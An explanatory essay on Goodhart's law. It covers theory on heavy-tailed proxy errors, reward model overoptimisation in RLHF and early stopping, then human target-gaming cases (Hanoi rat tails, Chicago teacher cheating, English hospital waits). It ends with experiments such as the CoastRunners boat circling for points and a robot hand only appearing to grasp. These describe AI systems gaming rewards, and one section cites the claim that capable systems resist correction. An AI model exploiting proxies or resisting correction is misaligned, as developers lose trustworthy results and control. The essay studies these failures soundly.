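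Power laws behave this way because an error large enough to pass a threshold tends to be well above it. If β is 4, errors of at least x average 1.5x. Among options that score at least 10, those with a goal value of 0 have errors of at least 10, so their scores average 15. Those with a goal value of 1 have errors of at least 9, which average 13.5, so their scores average 14.5, lower than those of the worse options.

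The goal and the error can both follow power laws. If the goal's tail is heavier, extreme scores come mostly from extremely good options, so the measure becomes an almost perfect guide at the top. If the error's tail is heavier, selection eventually becomes harmful as it gets stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting less than about the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. This is too strict as general advice. It comes from cases with thick-tailed errors, and even there the damage may begin only when selection is much stricter. In one of their examples, where both quantities follow power laws, it begins only when selection keeps roughly the top one in four million.

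They also simulate a service that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever she has already seen. The designers know her original taste but underestimate how easily it shifts. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with her true satisfaction. The best algorithm gives her a satisfaction of 56,539, but the one that the measure ranks highest gives her only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real services, but it suggests that huge errors could arise when a small mistake about the user compounds with each recommendation.

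### When the error depends on the goal

In the models so far, except for the ten actions and the simulated service, the error has been independent of the goal. When errors are independent, even a heavy tail only returns the expected value of the goal to its level without selection. For selection to do worse than that, the errors must be larger, or more extreme, for bad options than for good ones.

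El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail the worse the goal is. Extreme scores then come mainly from extremely bad options, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. Checking only the average and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They first assume that the goal and the error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. For high thresholds m,

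E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They show that the goal keeps rising if a is greater than b. They call this "benign" because the goal rises even though its correlation with the measure among the top scores shrinks to zero. The numerator, a + c, is the covariance between the goal and the measure. So if the two are jointly normal and initially have a positive correlation, selecting on the measure never becomes harmful, however strong the selection.

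Their second example departs from it by giving the error a heavy tail and making large errors most likely when the goal is close to zero, its lowest possible value. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal approaches zero. With the error's scale set to 1, the expected goal is about 1/m^(k−1), where m is the selection threshold and a larger k means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 100, this is one ten-thousandth if k is 3 and one hundred-millionth if k is 5. The lighter tail makes the goal collapse faster because its extreme errors occur only alongside extremely low values of the goal. Knowing how heavy the tail is therefore isn't enough to predict the damage.

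The two papers use "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law strong only if the goal goes to its minimum. They call it weak if the goal rises and then falls back to its average, which the earlier paper called strong. A claim that a system faces a "strong Goodhart's law" could therefore mean either that further optimisation has begun to do harm or that it will end in the worst possible outcome.

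### Catastrophic Goodhart

These results have a direct application to chatbots. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

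D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability that the new model gives answer x and Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives it. The hope is that a chatbot that stays close to the original will not find the reward model's worst mistakes.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. Its answers may still be no better than the original model's.

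Suppose, for example, that the original model gives an answer whose error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The new model behaves the same way 99 per cent of the time, but 1 per cent of the time it gives answers with errors above 1,000. This raises the average reward by at least 10, and the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, so the penalty prevents such gains only if extreme errors are rare enough in the original model.

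Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality rises without limit as developers relax the penalty. They tested two fairly small reward models to see which kind of tail the rewards had, using 16,000 chatbot answers in one test and random strings of text in others. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one plot was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also failed to find the very high rewards with little penalty that the theorem about heavy tails requires. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models may differ.

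Light-tailed errors may not be enough to keep true quality rising as optimisation gets stronger. Researchers have observed true quality falling under strong optimisation even with reward models of this general kind, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the errors depend on quality. They give an example in which all the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. The top scores then come from mediocre answers with large errors, so quality stays bounded.

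The theorem also shows only that such chatbots exist, and Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. Developers can rule out the catastrophe by capping the reward, but a cap can create a new error. For example, a system that trades shares should distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one, and a cap may hide the difference.

### How a proxy turns against the goal without any luck

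*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains proxy failure without appealing to chance. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. Any policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat walls. A reward assigns a value to each action in each situation, so it corresponds to a direction in this space. A policy gets more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

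In a two-dimensional example, a teacher has up to ten hours a week and spends x hours on short exercises and y on reading whole books. The test score is 2x + y, while the children's true progress is x + 2y, so the test counts both activities but gives them the wrong weights. She starts with two hours of each and always changes her timetable in the direction that raises the test score fastest, a method called *steepest ascent*.

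| | Exercises (x) | Books (y) | Test score | True progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Ten hours full | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first she adds two hours of exercises for every hour of books. The proxy and the goal point in similar directions, about 37 degrees apart, so both rise. Once her week is full, she can still raise the score by swapping books for exercises, but each swap now reduces true progress. If exercises had contributed more to true progress than books, the swaps would have continued to help.

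Karwowski and colleagues show that the first stretch of optimisation always improves the true reward if it starts inside the walls and the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. Each new wall forces a change of direction, which may turn the path against the true reward. This risk grows as optimisation continues, because the path points less and less directly toward the proxy. The risk is smaller if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small.

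They tested this on thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. We can't infer from this how often that happens in practice, because developers do not choose their rewards at random.

### A rule for stopping early

The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that its angle from the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that she should stop as soon as

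(gain in proxy reward) ÷ (distance moved) < ‖R‖ × sin θ

where R is the proxy reward and ‖R‖ is its length. In words, she should stop when the proxy is rising so slowly that some true reward within the angle θ might be falling.

In the teacher's case, ‖R‖ is √5, or about 2.24. The test score rises by 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch, but by only 0.71 along the wall. If she knows that the angle is at most 37 degrees, the threshold is about 1.34, so she stops at the wall and keeps the 14 units of true progress. If she wrongly believes that the angle is at most 10 degrees, the threshold is 0.39, so she continues along the wall to the end.

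The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it guards against a decline in any true reward that the angle allows. Suppose true progress were 3x + y, which is only about 8 degrees from the test. Sliding along the wall would raise it from 22 to 30, but a teacher who allowed for 37 degrees would still stop at 22.

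The rule therefore depends on the estimate of θ, and may provide no protection if that estimate is too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by asking experts to judge some of the results directly. This is possible if the experts can recognise good outcomes, even though nobody can write down a formula for them.

### The argument for a limit on optimisation

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the results about tails to argue that general-purpose AI systems need a "principled limit" on how far developers optimise them. They first say that training never produces a system that fully achieves its training objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite, and that the objective never fully captures what the developers want. Some gap will therefore always remain between the developers' goal and the system's behaviour.

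They then argue that this gap is likely to have a heavier tail than the goal, because human preferences are complicated and the system can go wrong in any of the many respects its objective doesn't specify. They conclude that harmful over-optimisation is a "plausible default", and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance because nobody can write down the true goal. They also expect capable systems to protect themselves and acquire resources, since both are useful for almost any purpose. If so, developers who pass the breaking point may be unable to go back, so they should stop training early or restrict the size of the model.

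It is hard to disagree that there is always a gap, but we can't infer how heavy its tail is from the fact that it exists, and Maier and colleagues do not measure one. Having many ways to go wrong doesn't guarantee a heavy tail either, because many small, independent errors usually add up to a roughly normal distribution, which is the harmless case. A heavy tail is more plausible if mistakes amplify one another, as they did in the simulated recommendation service.

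Maier and colleagues also claim that avoiding the harmful outcome requires the gap to have a thinner tail than the goal. This isn't true in general. A normally distributed gap with three times the goal's variance has a thicker tail, yet the goal keeps rising. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific distributions, but they treat relative thickness as what matters most. Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, where the lighter tail did more damage, counts against that view.

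None of this shows that strong optimisation is safe. In the examples of the ten actions with unequal errors and the teacher's timetable, harm occurred without heavy-tailed errors. The case for caution would be stronger if it also relied on these examples, because it would then hold even if real errors turned out to be light-tailed.

The premise about the breaking point is more convincing, but it supports less than Maier and colleagues infer from it. Developers who cannot locate the point in advance might still notice when they have passed it, if they regularly check the system against a separate measure of what they want. Noticing afterwards may be enough for a reading programme, but it is not enough if the first serious failure is irreversible. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that capable systems will resist correction, which Maier and colleagues take from earlier work.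 They also cite philosophers who dispute it.

Not knowing the breaking point also makes it hard to choose where to stop. With the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier table, the best place to stop was at a score of about 3. Stopping at 1 would give less than half of the available benefit, and by 10 more than half would already have been lost. Karwowski and colleagues can say where to stop because they assume a limit on how wrong the proxy is. Maier and colleagues recommend leaving a safety margin, but without a similar assumption a developer can't tell whether the margin is too small, needlessly large or already used up.

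## Records of targets and bounties in human institutions

Records can show what people do when they are paid to raise a measure, which theorems about how measures fail cannot. In 1902, during a worldwide plague epidemic, the French colonial government of Hanoi first sent out hunters to kill the city's rats, which spread the disease. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* repeats a figure of 20,112 rats killed on one day in June. The government wanted faster progress, and labour strikes were getting in the way, so it offered the public a bounty of one cent per rat. To collect it, people only had to hand in the tail.

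Officials then began to notice live rats without tails. The catchers were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so they could breed and supply more tails.

The historian Michael Vann told the story of the Hanoi rat hunt in a 2018 book that is partly a graphic novel, and he discusses it in a Made in China Journal interview, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. In a Saigoneer interview, *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, he calls it a story of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful".

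Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails as a proxy for dead rats, which were in turn a proxy for less plague. Tails became a poor measure of dead rats because people could cut off a rat's tail without killing it. It is less clear whether the bounty left Hanoi with more rats than it would otherwise have had. A rat released without its tail would breed about as much as it would have anyway, so the city only wasted a cent. But the bounty made things worse if people released rats they would otherwise have killed. Settling this would take a count of living rats, and the surviving records are patchy. The episode shows people gaming a measure, but it may not be an example of proxy failure.

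The officials evidently did not foresee the trick, or they would have asked for the whole rat, but the catchers soon saw it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this was an adversarial failure. An official could have anticipated it by asking how he, as a catcher, would earn the most from one live rat.

### The cobras of Delhi

According to a famous story, usually set in Delhi, British officials offered a reward for cobras, and people bred the snakes to collect it. When the officials cancelled the reward, the breeders released their snakes. The German economist Horst Siebert named this the "cobra effect" in 2001. Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, later searched old newspapers and government files for the event. In *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the group reports finding no documented case of breeding and no prosecution. None of the documents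 it cites concerns a bounty in Delhi.

In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province in southern India, offered two annas for every venomous snake. It paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and for 425,057 in March 1873. After spending £15,728 in a year, it halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. That September a newspaper mentioned an allegation that some people bred cobras for the money. The writer was sceptical, because the province had so much scrubland that people seemed unlikely to run out of wild snakes.

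In 1877 the government of Bombay argued that raising its rewards for dead snakes "would be simply to put a premium on breeding them", although it did not mention any actual breeders. Ten years later it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary thought breeding "highly improbable" and had never heard of a cobra breeding in captivity. He suspected that the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched, in case the young snakes were venomous. Joseph Fayrer, a leading authority on snakebite, wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay because the snakes took so long to grow.

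The naturalists are better witnesses than Fayrer, who supported rewards for killing dangerous animals and so had a motive to dismiss an objection to them. Friends of Snakes Society considers his opinion especially useful because of that support, but it seems a reason to trust him less. Missing records cannot prove that nobody bred snakes for money, since anyone who did would have kept quiet about it. But without better evidence, the Delhi story should not count as an example of a bounty that backfired.

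Officials in Bombay predicted in writing that people would breed snakes to collect the rewards, although people tell this story as an example of a consequence that nobody foresaw. There is no good evidence that the breeding happened. Fayrer estimated that snakes killed more than 20,000 people a year in India. If higher rewards would have reduced that number, the officials' mistaken fear of breeders led to more deaths.

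### Finding cheating teachers in the answer sheets

Teachers who cheat for their pupils also keep quiet about it. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, found a way to use the pupils' answers alone to estimate how many teachers cheated. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in grades three to seven gave on a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics between 1993 and 2000. After exclusions, they had more than 40,000 classroom-years of data.

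A teacher who changes answers is likely to leave two traces. One is a large gain in scores that vanishes the next year, because the pupils never learned the material. Jacob and Levitt ranked the classes by their gains, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year gets about 1.71, while a class that ranks in the middle both years gets 0.5.

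The other trace of cheating is an unusual pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to correct the same few questions for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt looked for the block of identical answers least likely to arise by chance. They also measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in certain questions, and whether the class got hard questions right but easy ones wrong. In one suspicious class, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test. The class gained 1.7 years' progress in one year, and its average fell the year after.

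Honest classes sometimes show these traces too. If the traces are unrelated in honest classes, we can estimate how many classes would show both by chance and subtract them:

cheating classes ≈ B − N × S × A

Here N is the number of classes, B is the number showing both traces, and S and A are the rates at which honest classes show the score trace and the answer trace. Jacob and Levitt estimated S and A from classes that were only moderately suspicious on the other trace, since few of these were likely to be cheating. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 classes, S is 3 per cent and A is 4 per cent. About 1.2 honest classes would then show both traces by chance. If 12 classes show both, about 11 of them probably cheated, but we can't tell for certain which ones.

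Jacob and Levitt found cheating on 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of individual tests, depending on how strictly they defined the traces of cheating. Between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent of classrooms cheated on at least one test in a given year, which they summarise as a minimum of 4 to 5 per cent. The figure is a minimum because their method misses subtler cheating, such as giving pupils extra time.

Researchers altered some answer sheets to test how often a method for detecting cheating by teachers would miss it. When they corrected six questions for half of a class, the method caught just over half of the crude cases and more than a third of the cleverer ones. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3 per cent of classes whose simulated gains came from good teaching. However, when they simulated a good teacher who improved nine answers for every pupil, the method flagged her nearly 40 per cent of the time. Such gains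 are very rare in practice, but a school that wanted to discipline teachers would need a stricter test.

Other checks support the estimate. The method found no cheating when a computer shuffled pupils into imaginary classes. Among the classes with the largest gains in reading, those with ordinary answers kept 81 per cent of their extra gain the following year, while those with the most suspicious answers kept less than 13 per cent.

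### How the teachers responded to pressure

In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum. Before this, teachers had cheated on about 1 per cent of tests. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised this rate by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65. Classes equally far above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

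Before the reforms, teachers who cheated tended to help their better pupils, and afterwards they shifted toward weaker ones. Cheating was about 50 per cent more common when teachers gave the test to their own class. It was 65 per cent less common in classes that mixed two grades, where a teacher would need two sets of answers to cheat. This whole pattern is hard to explain without cheating.

The effect on the city's results was nevertheless tiny. Suppose the reforms led teachers to cheat in an extra 0.5 per cent of classes, and that each cheat raised scores by two full years of progress, which is more than Jacob and Levitt observed. The average for the city would rise by

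0.005 × 2 = 0.01

years, or about two days of schooling. Cheating therefore can't explain much of the improvement that Chicago reported after the reforms.

This case supports Campbell's claim that pressure corrupts an indicator, at least in some classrooms, but it doesn't show that the pressure reduced learning. Jacob and Levitt designed their method to ignore teachers who merely drilled for the test, so they could not say whether honest teachers taught better or worse. Some children probably moved up a grade when they needed more help, but Jacob and Levitt didn't count them.

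Chicago had reason to expect cheating. In the mid-1980s an investigator had 23 suspect schools and 17 others retested under tighter supervision, and the suspect schools did much worse. After Jacob and Levitt's work, the city fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the Chicago Maroon. The newspaper wrote that the model had "conclusively proved" widespread cheating, but Jacob and Levitt claimed less and warned that they could not identify any single classroom with certainty.

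### Waiting times in English hospitals

In 2000 the English government promised that by March 2001 nobody would wait more than 18 months for planned hospital treatment. It then lowered the limit in steps, to six months by December 2005. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs, and the government published a star rating for each hospital.

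England reported much shorter hospital waits than the rest of the UK, which did not use its system of targets. In March 2003 almost no patients in England were reported to have been waiting for more than a year, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Other services had similar targets, and ambulances were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some ambulance services had reported reaching only 40 per cent in that time, but by 2003 even the worst reported nearly 70 per cent.

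*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collects evidence that some ambulance services and hospitals gamed their targets. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, which left a suspicious number of calls at just under eight minutes. Some emergency departments made patients wait outside in ambulances until they could be sure of treating them within the four-hour limit. Others had to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency patient they admitted, so they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that they dealt with 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients recalled being dealt with in that time.

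A large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and the real number was probably higher. This is a clear case of proxy failure, because the target measured how long people waited for their first appointment rather than whether patients kept their sight.

Bevan and Hood also worried that targets change the people who work under them. They distinguished "honest triers", who share the government's goals and report their results truthfully, from "reactive gamers", who share the goals but manipulate the figures when they have a reason and an opportunity. They suspected that honest managers start to game when they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. This is plausible, but it would be a change in the managers' methods rather than their goals, because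 a reactive gamer by definition still wants patients to get better. Evidence of changed goals would have to include managers who had come to care more about their star ratings than about patients.

Their evidence also can't show how common gaming was. The studies they cite found it in 7 to 33 per cent of organisations. They acknowledge that nobody had audited the whole system and that most of the evidence came to light by chance, through inquiries and anecdotes.

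### A comparison with Scotland

Waiting times might have fallen without the targets, so we need some idea of what would have happened otherwise. This was one of Merton's problems of method. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, took advantage of the fact that England and Scotland had a common health policy until 1999, after which only England adopted the strict targets. They estimated

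(change in England) − (change in Scotland)

This removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. It assumes that waiting times in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the targets.

The targets appear to have shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. These figures come from the changes in each country, which can be calculated from the published estimates. The changes are in days and exclude a trend that the countries shared.

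| | Scotland | England | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −0.6 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Median | −2.2 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| 75th percentile | +0.4 | −11.0 | −11.4 |
| 90th percentile | +48.2 | −7.2 | −55.4 |
| Average | +12.0 | −0.7 | −12.7 |

Most of the 55 days comes from a rise in Scottish waiting times that did not happen in England. If something peculiar to Scotland caused that rise, the comparison overstates the targets' effect. This is possible, because Scotland was reorganising its health service at the time. However, waiting times followed a similar path in Wales and Northern Ireland, which makes a purely Scottish cause less likely. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales instead and, according to Propper and colleagues, also found shorter waits in England. Gwyn Bevan also helped to document the gaming.

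In a companion paper, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) found that the comparison with Scotland gave different results with published and unpublished figures. But with either set, the targets reduced the proportion of people who waited a long time.

Gaming is unlikely to explain the whole result. The government judged hospitals by their waiting lists, which managers could improve by temporarily suspending patients from them. Propper and colleagues instead measured the time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission itself, which a suspension would not have shortened. But their measure includes only patients who were eventually admitted, so it misses anyone whom a hospital struck off the list and never treated.

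### Whether other patients paid for the shorter waits

The multivariable models of neglected features predict that hospitals would cut whatever the targets left out. Propper and colleagues looked for such cuts and mostly did not find them. Planned admissions rose by 11 per cent, and hospitals did not admit fewer emergency patients or send people home sooner. The researchers found no sign that hospitals made urgent patients wait behind less urgent ones who were about to breach the waiting-time limit, although the shortest waits became about a day longer. Hospitals did manipulate their waiting lists by suspending and removing patients. But deaths did not increase, and the quality of care improved on some measures.

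The study's finding is compatible with 25 people having gone blind, because a count of deaths does not include loss of sight and a count of emergency admissions does not include cancelled follow-up appointments. A national average can also improve while one clinic seriously harms its patients. The study is therefore evidence against the targets having caused widespread harm of the kinds it measured. It cannot rule out harm in places where nobody collected comparable figures, which is also where a manager under pressure would be most likely to save money and time.

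Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018) quotes economists who estimated the effects of the four-hour limit in emergency departments from how patients' departures bunched around the deadline. They found that the limit cut waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected. It also distorted medical decisions, as critics had feared, because doctors gave more intensive treatment and admitted more people to expensive hospital beds. Yet deaths fell by 14 per cent. The economists think the shorter waits were responsible, though they describe the evidence as strongly suggestive rather than conclusive.

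Bevan and Hood listed a peak in departures at four hours as a sign of gaming. Some hospitals probably were gaming the target, but the same peak can appear when doctors really do hurry. The peak shows that people are responding to the target, but not whether their response helps or harms.

The possibility of gaming was foreseen. When the government announced the targets, doctors, commentators and members of the public warned that hospitals might "hit the target but miss the point". They were right about some hospitals, but they do not seem to have predicted the good result, that waits would fall without a general decline in care.

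### Which stories people retell

The Hanoi rats make a better story than a hospital where patients waited 13 days less, so any collection of failed targets gives a distorted picture of how often targets fail. Suppose governments set 1,000 targets, of which 20 fail spectacularly. If writers retell half of the spectacular failures but only one in a hundred of the other cases, a reader will see 10 spectacular failures and about 10 others, and might conclude that half of all targets end in disaster, when only 2 per cent do.

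Selection can also work in the opposite direction, leaving failures out of the record because people hide them. Of nine English hospital organisations that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, five were caught only after pressure from outsiders. Jacob and Levitt's estimate is also a minimum. So a history of targets probably contains too many spectacular failures and too few quiet ones, and we can't assume that these errors cancel out.

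Jacob and Levitt examined classes across a whole city, suspicious or not, so their estimate does not depend on which scandals reached the newspapers. But their figure of 4 or 5 per cent is the rate of cheating classrooms under one testing system, not the share of targets that backfire. Propper and colleagues studied the hospital targets because Scotland provided a comparison, and they would have had a result to publish whatever they found. Two or three such studies are far too few to estimate how often targets do more harm than good.

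In 2024, the neuroscientist Yohan John and colleagues made the more general claim that proxy failure is an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems. They argue that whenever someone rewards or selects others using an imperfect proxy, the resulting pressure tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They apply the idea to brains and peacocks' tails as well as to bounties and performance targets, and they accept that the failure is often only partial.

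The English hospitals fit this claim well, since the targets created pressure to manipulate the figures and some managers gave in to it. But the claim would have fitted equally well if waiting times had risen, because an inherent risk can do a little damage or a lot. It gives a government reason to expect gaming, but no way to judge whether the gaming will outweigh the benefits. The hospital studies suggest that this depends partly on how poor performance was beforehand. English patients had been waiting much longer than Scottish ones, so English hospitals had a lot of room to improve without cheating.

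The claim is also harder to interpret outside human institutions. A health minister can say that she wanted patients to keep their sight, so we can tell when a target has failed to achieve that. Nobody set a goal for the peacock's tail, so a biologist who calls it a proxy failure has to decide whether it fails the peahen who uses it to choose a mate, the peacock who has to carry it, or the species as a whole.

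## Experiments in which AI systems raise the measure and miss the goal

The designers of an AI system can tell us what they wanted it to do. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted a program to race boats in the video game CoastRunners. They trained it to raise the game's score, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for making progress round it. The program found a lagoon where its boat could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) later explained that points for intermediate steps can make a task easier to learn but can also change which strategy earns the most. Circling was a better way to earn points than finishing the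 race, so the failure was not due to luck.

### A large model in place of human judges

Anyone watching the boat could see that it was not racing, but to tell whether a chatbot is getting worse, people have to read and compare many answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this work by using a large reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and they called it the "gold" model because they treated its scores as the truth.

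The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used most of these choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They then optimised a chatbot's answers for a proxy's score and measured the gold score of the same answers at every level of optimisation. Because the answers were not optimised directly for the gold score, it is the kind of separate measure needed to test the strong claim about proxies.

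Gao and colleagues applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the chatbot writes n answers to a question and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The chatbot itself does not change. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot so that it tends to write answers with high proxy scores. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from the original chatbot's, using the square root of the KL divergence:

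d = √KL

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and choosing the best of 60,000, the largest number tested, gives about 3.2. Searching through sixty times as many answers therefore increases d by only about 30 per cent.

### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues set the original chatbot's gold score to zero and found that two formulas fitted what happened next:

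best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the average gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α represents the gain from optimisation and β the growing damage from the proxy's mistakes.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.1 in best-of-n selection, values invented for illustration. The gold score is 2.1 at d = 3, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and falls to 2.1 at d = 7 and zero at d = 10. At d = 10, the answers are no better than the original ones, although their proxy scores are much higher. Reaching d = 5 by this method would take almost 200 billion answers to each question. In the actual experiment with a proxy of 12 million parameters, the gold score peaked at a much smaller d.

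The best-of-n curve always returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at e times the distance of its peak (about 2.7 times). The higher ratio does not make reinforcement learning safer, because that method has to move the chatbot much further to achieve the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal distances, the results looked much more alike.

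Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. But they found both formulas by trying out different shapes, so no theory explains why the curves have these shapes. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the expected goal would keep rising with the measure, so such errors could not have produced the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, the longer answers in a proxy's training data may usually be better, so the proxy learns to give long answers high scores. A chatbot optimised against that proxy then writes far longer answers than any in the training data, and the extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies had a smaller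 β, which suggests that they made fewer mistakes of this kind. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues also tried the usual remedy of penalising the chatbot for moving too far from the original model. The penalty made the chatbot stop moving away sooner, but it did not raise its gold score at any given distance, so ending the training early would have done as well. They warn that this result may depend on the details of their training.

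The main weakness of the design is that it uses a gold model in place of people's judgements. People sometimes prefer answers or actions that only look right. For instance, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such judgements would give the trick a high score, so it would pass as a success in the experiment. The curves show what happens when a small model imperfectly copies a large one, but they leave out the further gap between people's judgements and what they really want.

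### Whether more feedback solves the problem

Developers can collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes and retrain the proxy on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. If developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the proxy before each one, every round contributes

(d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k))

and the k rounds together give

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

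The gain from retraining is therefore βd ln k. A second round adds 0.69βd, but a fourth adds only 0.29βd. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), again with a large reward model in place of people. The proxies became more reliable from round to round, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third. This is roughly the pattern that the formula predicts, although Wolf and colleagues did not keep the total distance fixed. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far, rather than only the latest ones, worked best.

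However, a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method. A chatbot that learned bad habits in an early round also tended to keep them if the next round started from that chatbot. Going back to the original model each round was more reliable but limited how much the chatbot could improve.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the proxy. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score rose very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln M). If the score were proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent.

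The experiments clearly rule out a score that grows in proportion to M or √M. They are less decisive about the exact formula, because ln M without the square root fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The researchers reported only the height of the peaks, so their results do not show whether the score falls more slowly after the peak when the proxy has more data. They also used the proxies only to select among answers a chatbot had already written, not to train one.

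Together, the later studies support the finding that a learned proxy stops being a good guide at some point, and they show that developers can move this point. But all of them used a reward model to represent what people want.

### Whether more capable systems fail more badly

Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that both exploited the proxy about equally fast, though they had expected the larger one to do so faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was about the same. The larger chatbot started with better answers and gained less from optimisation.

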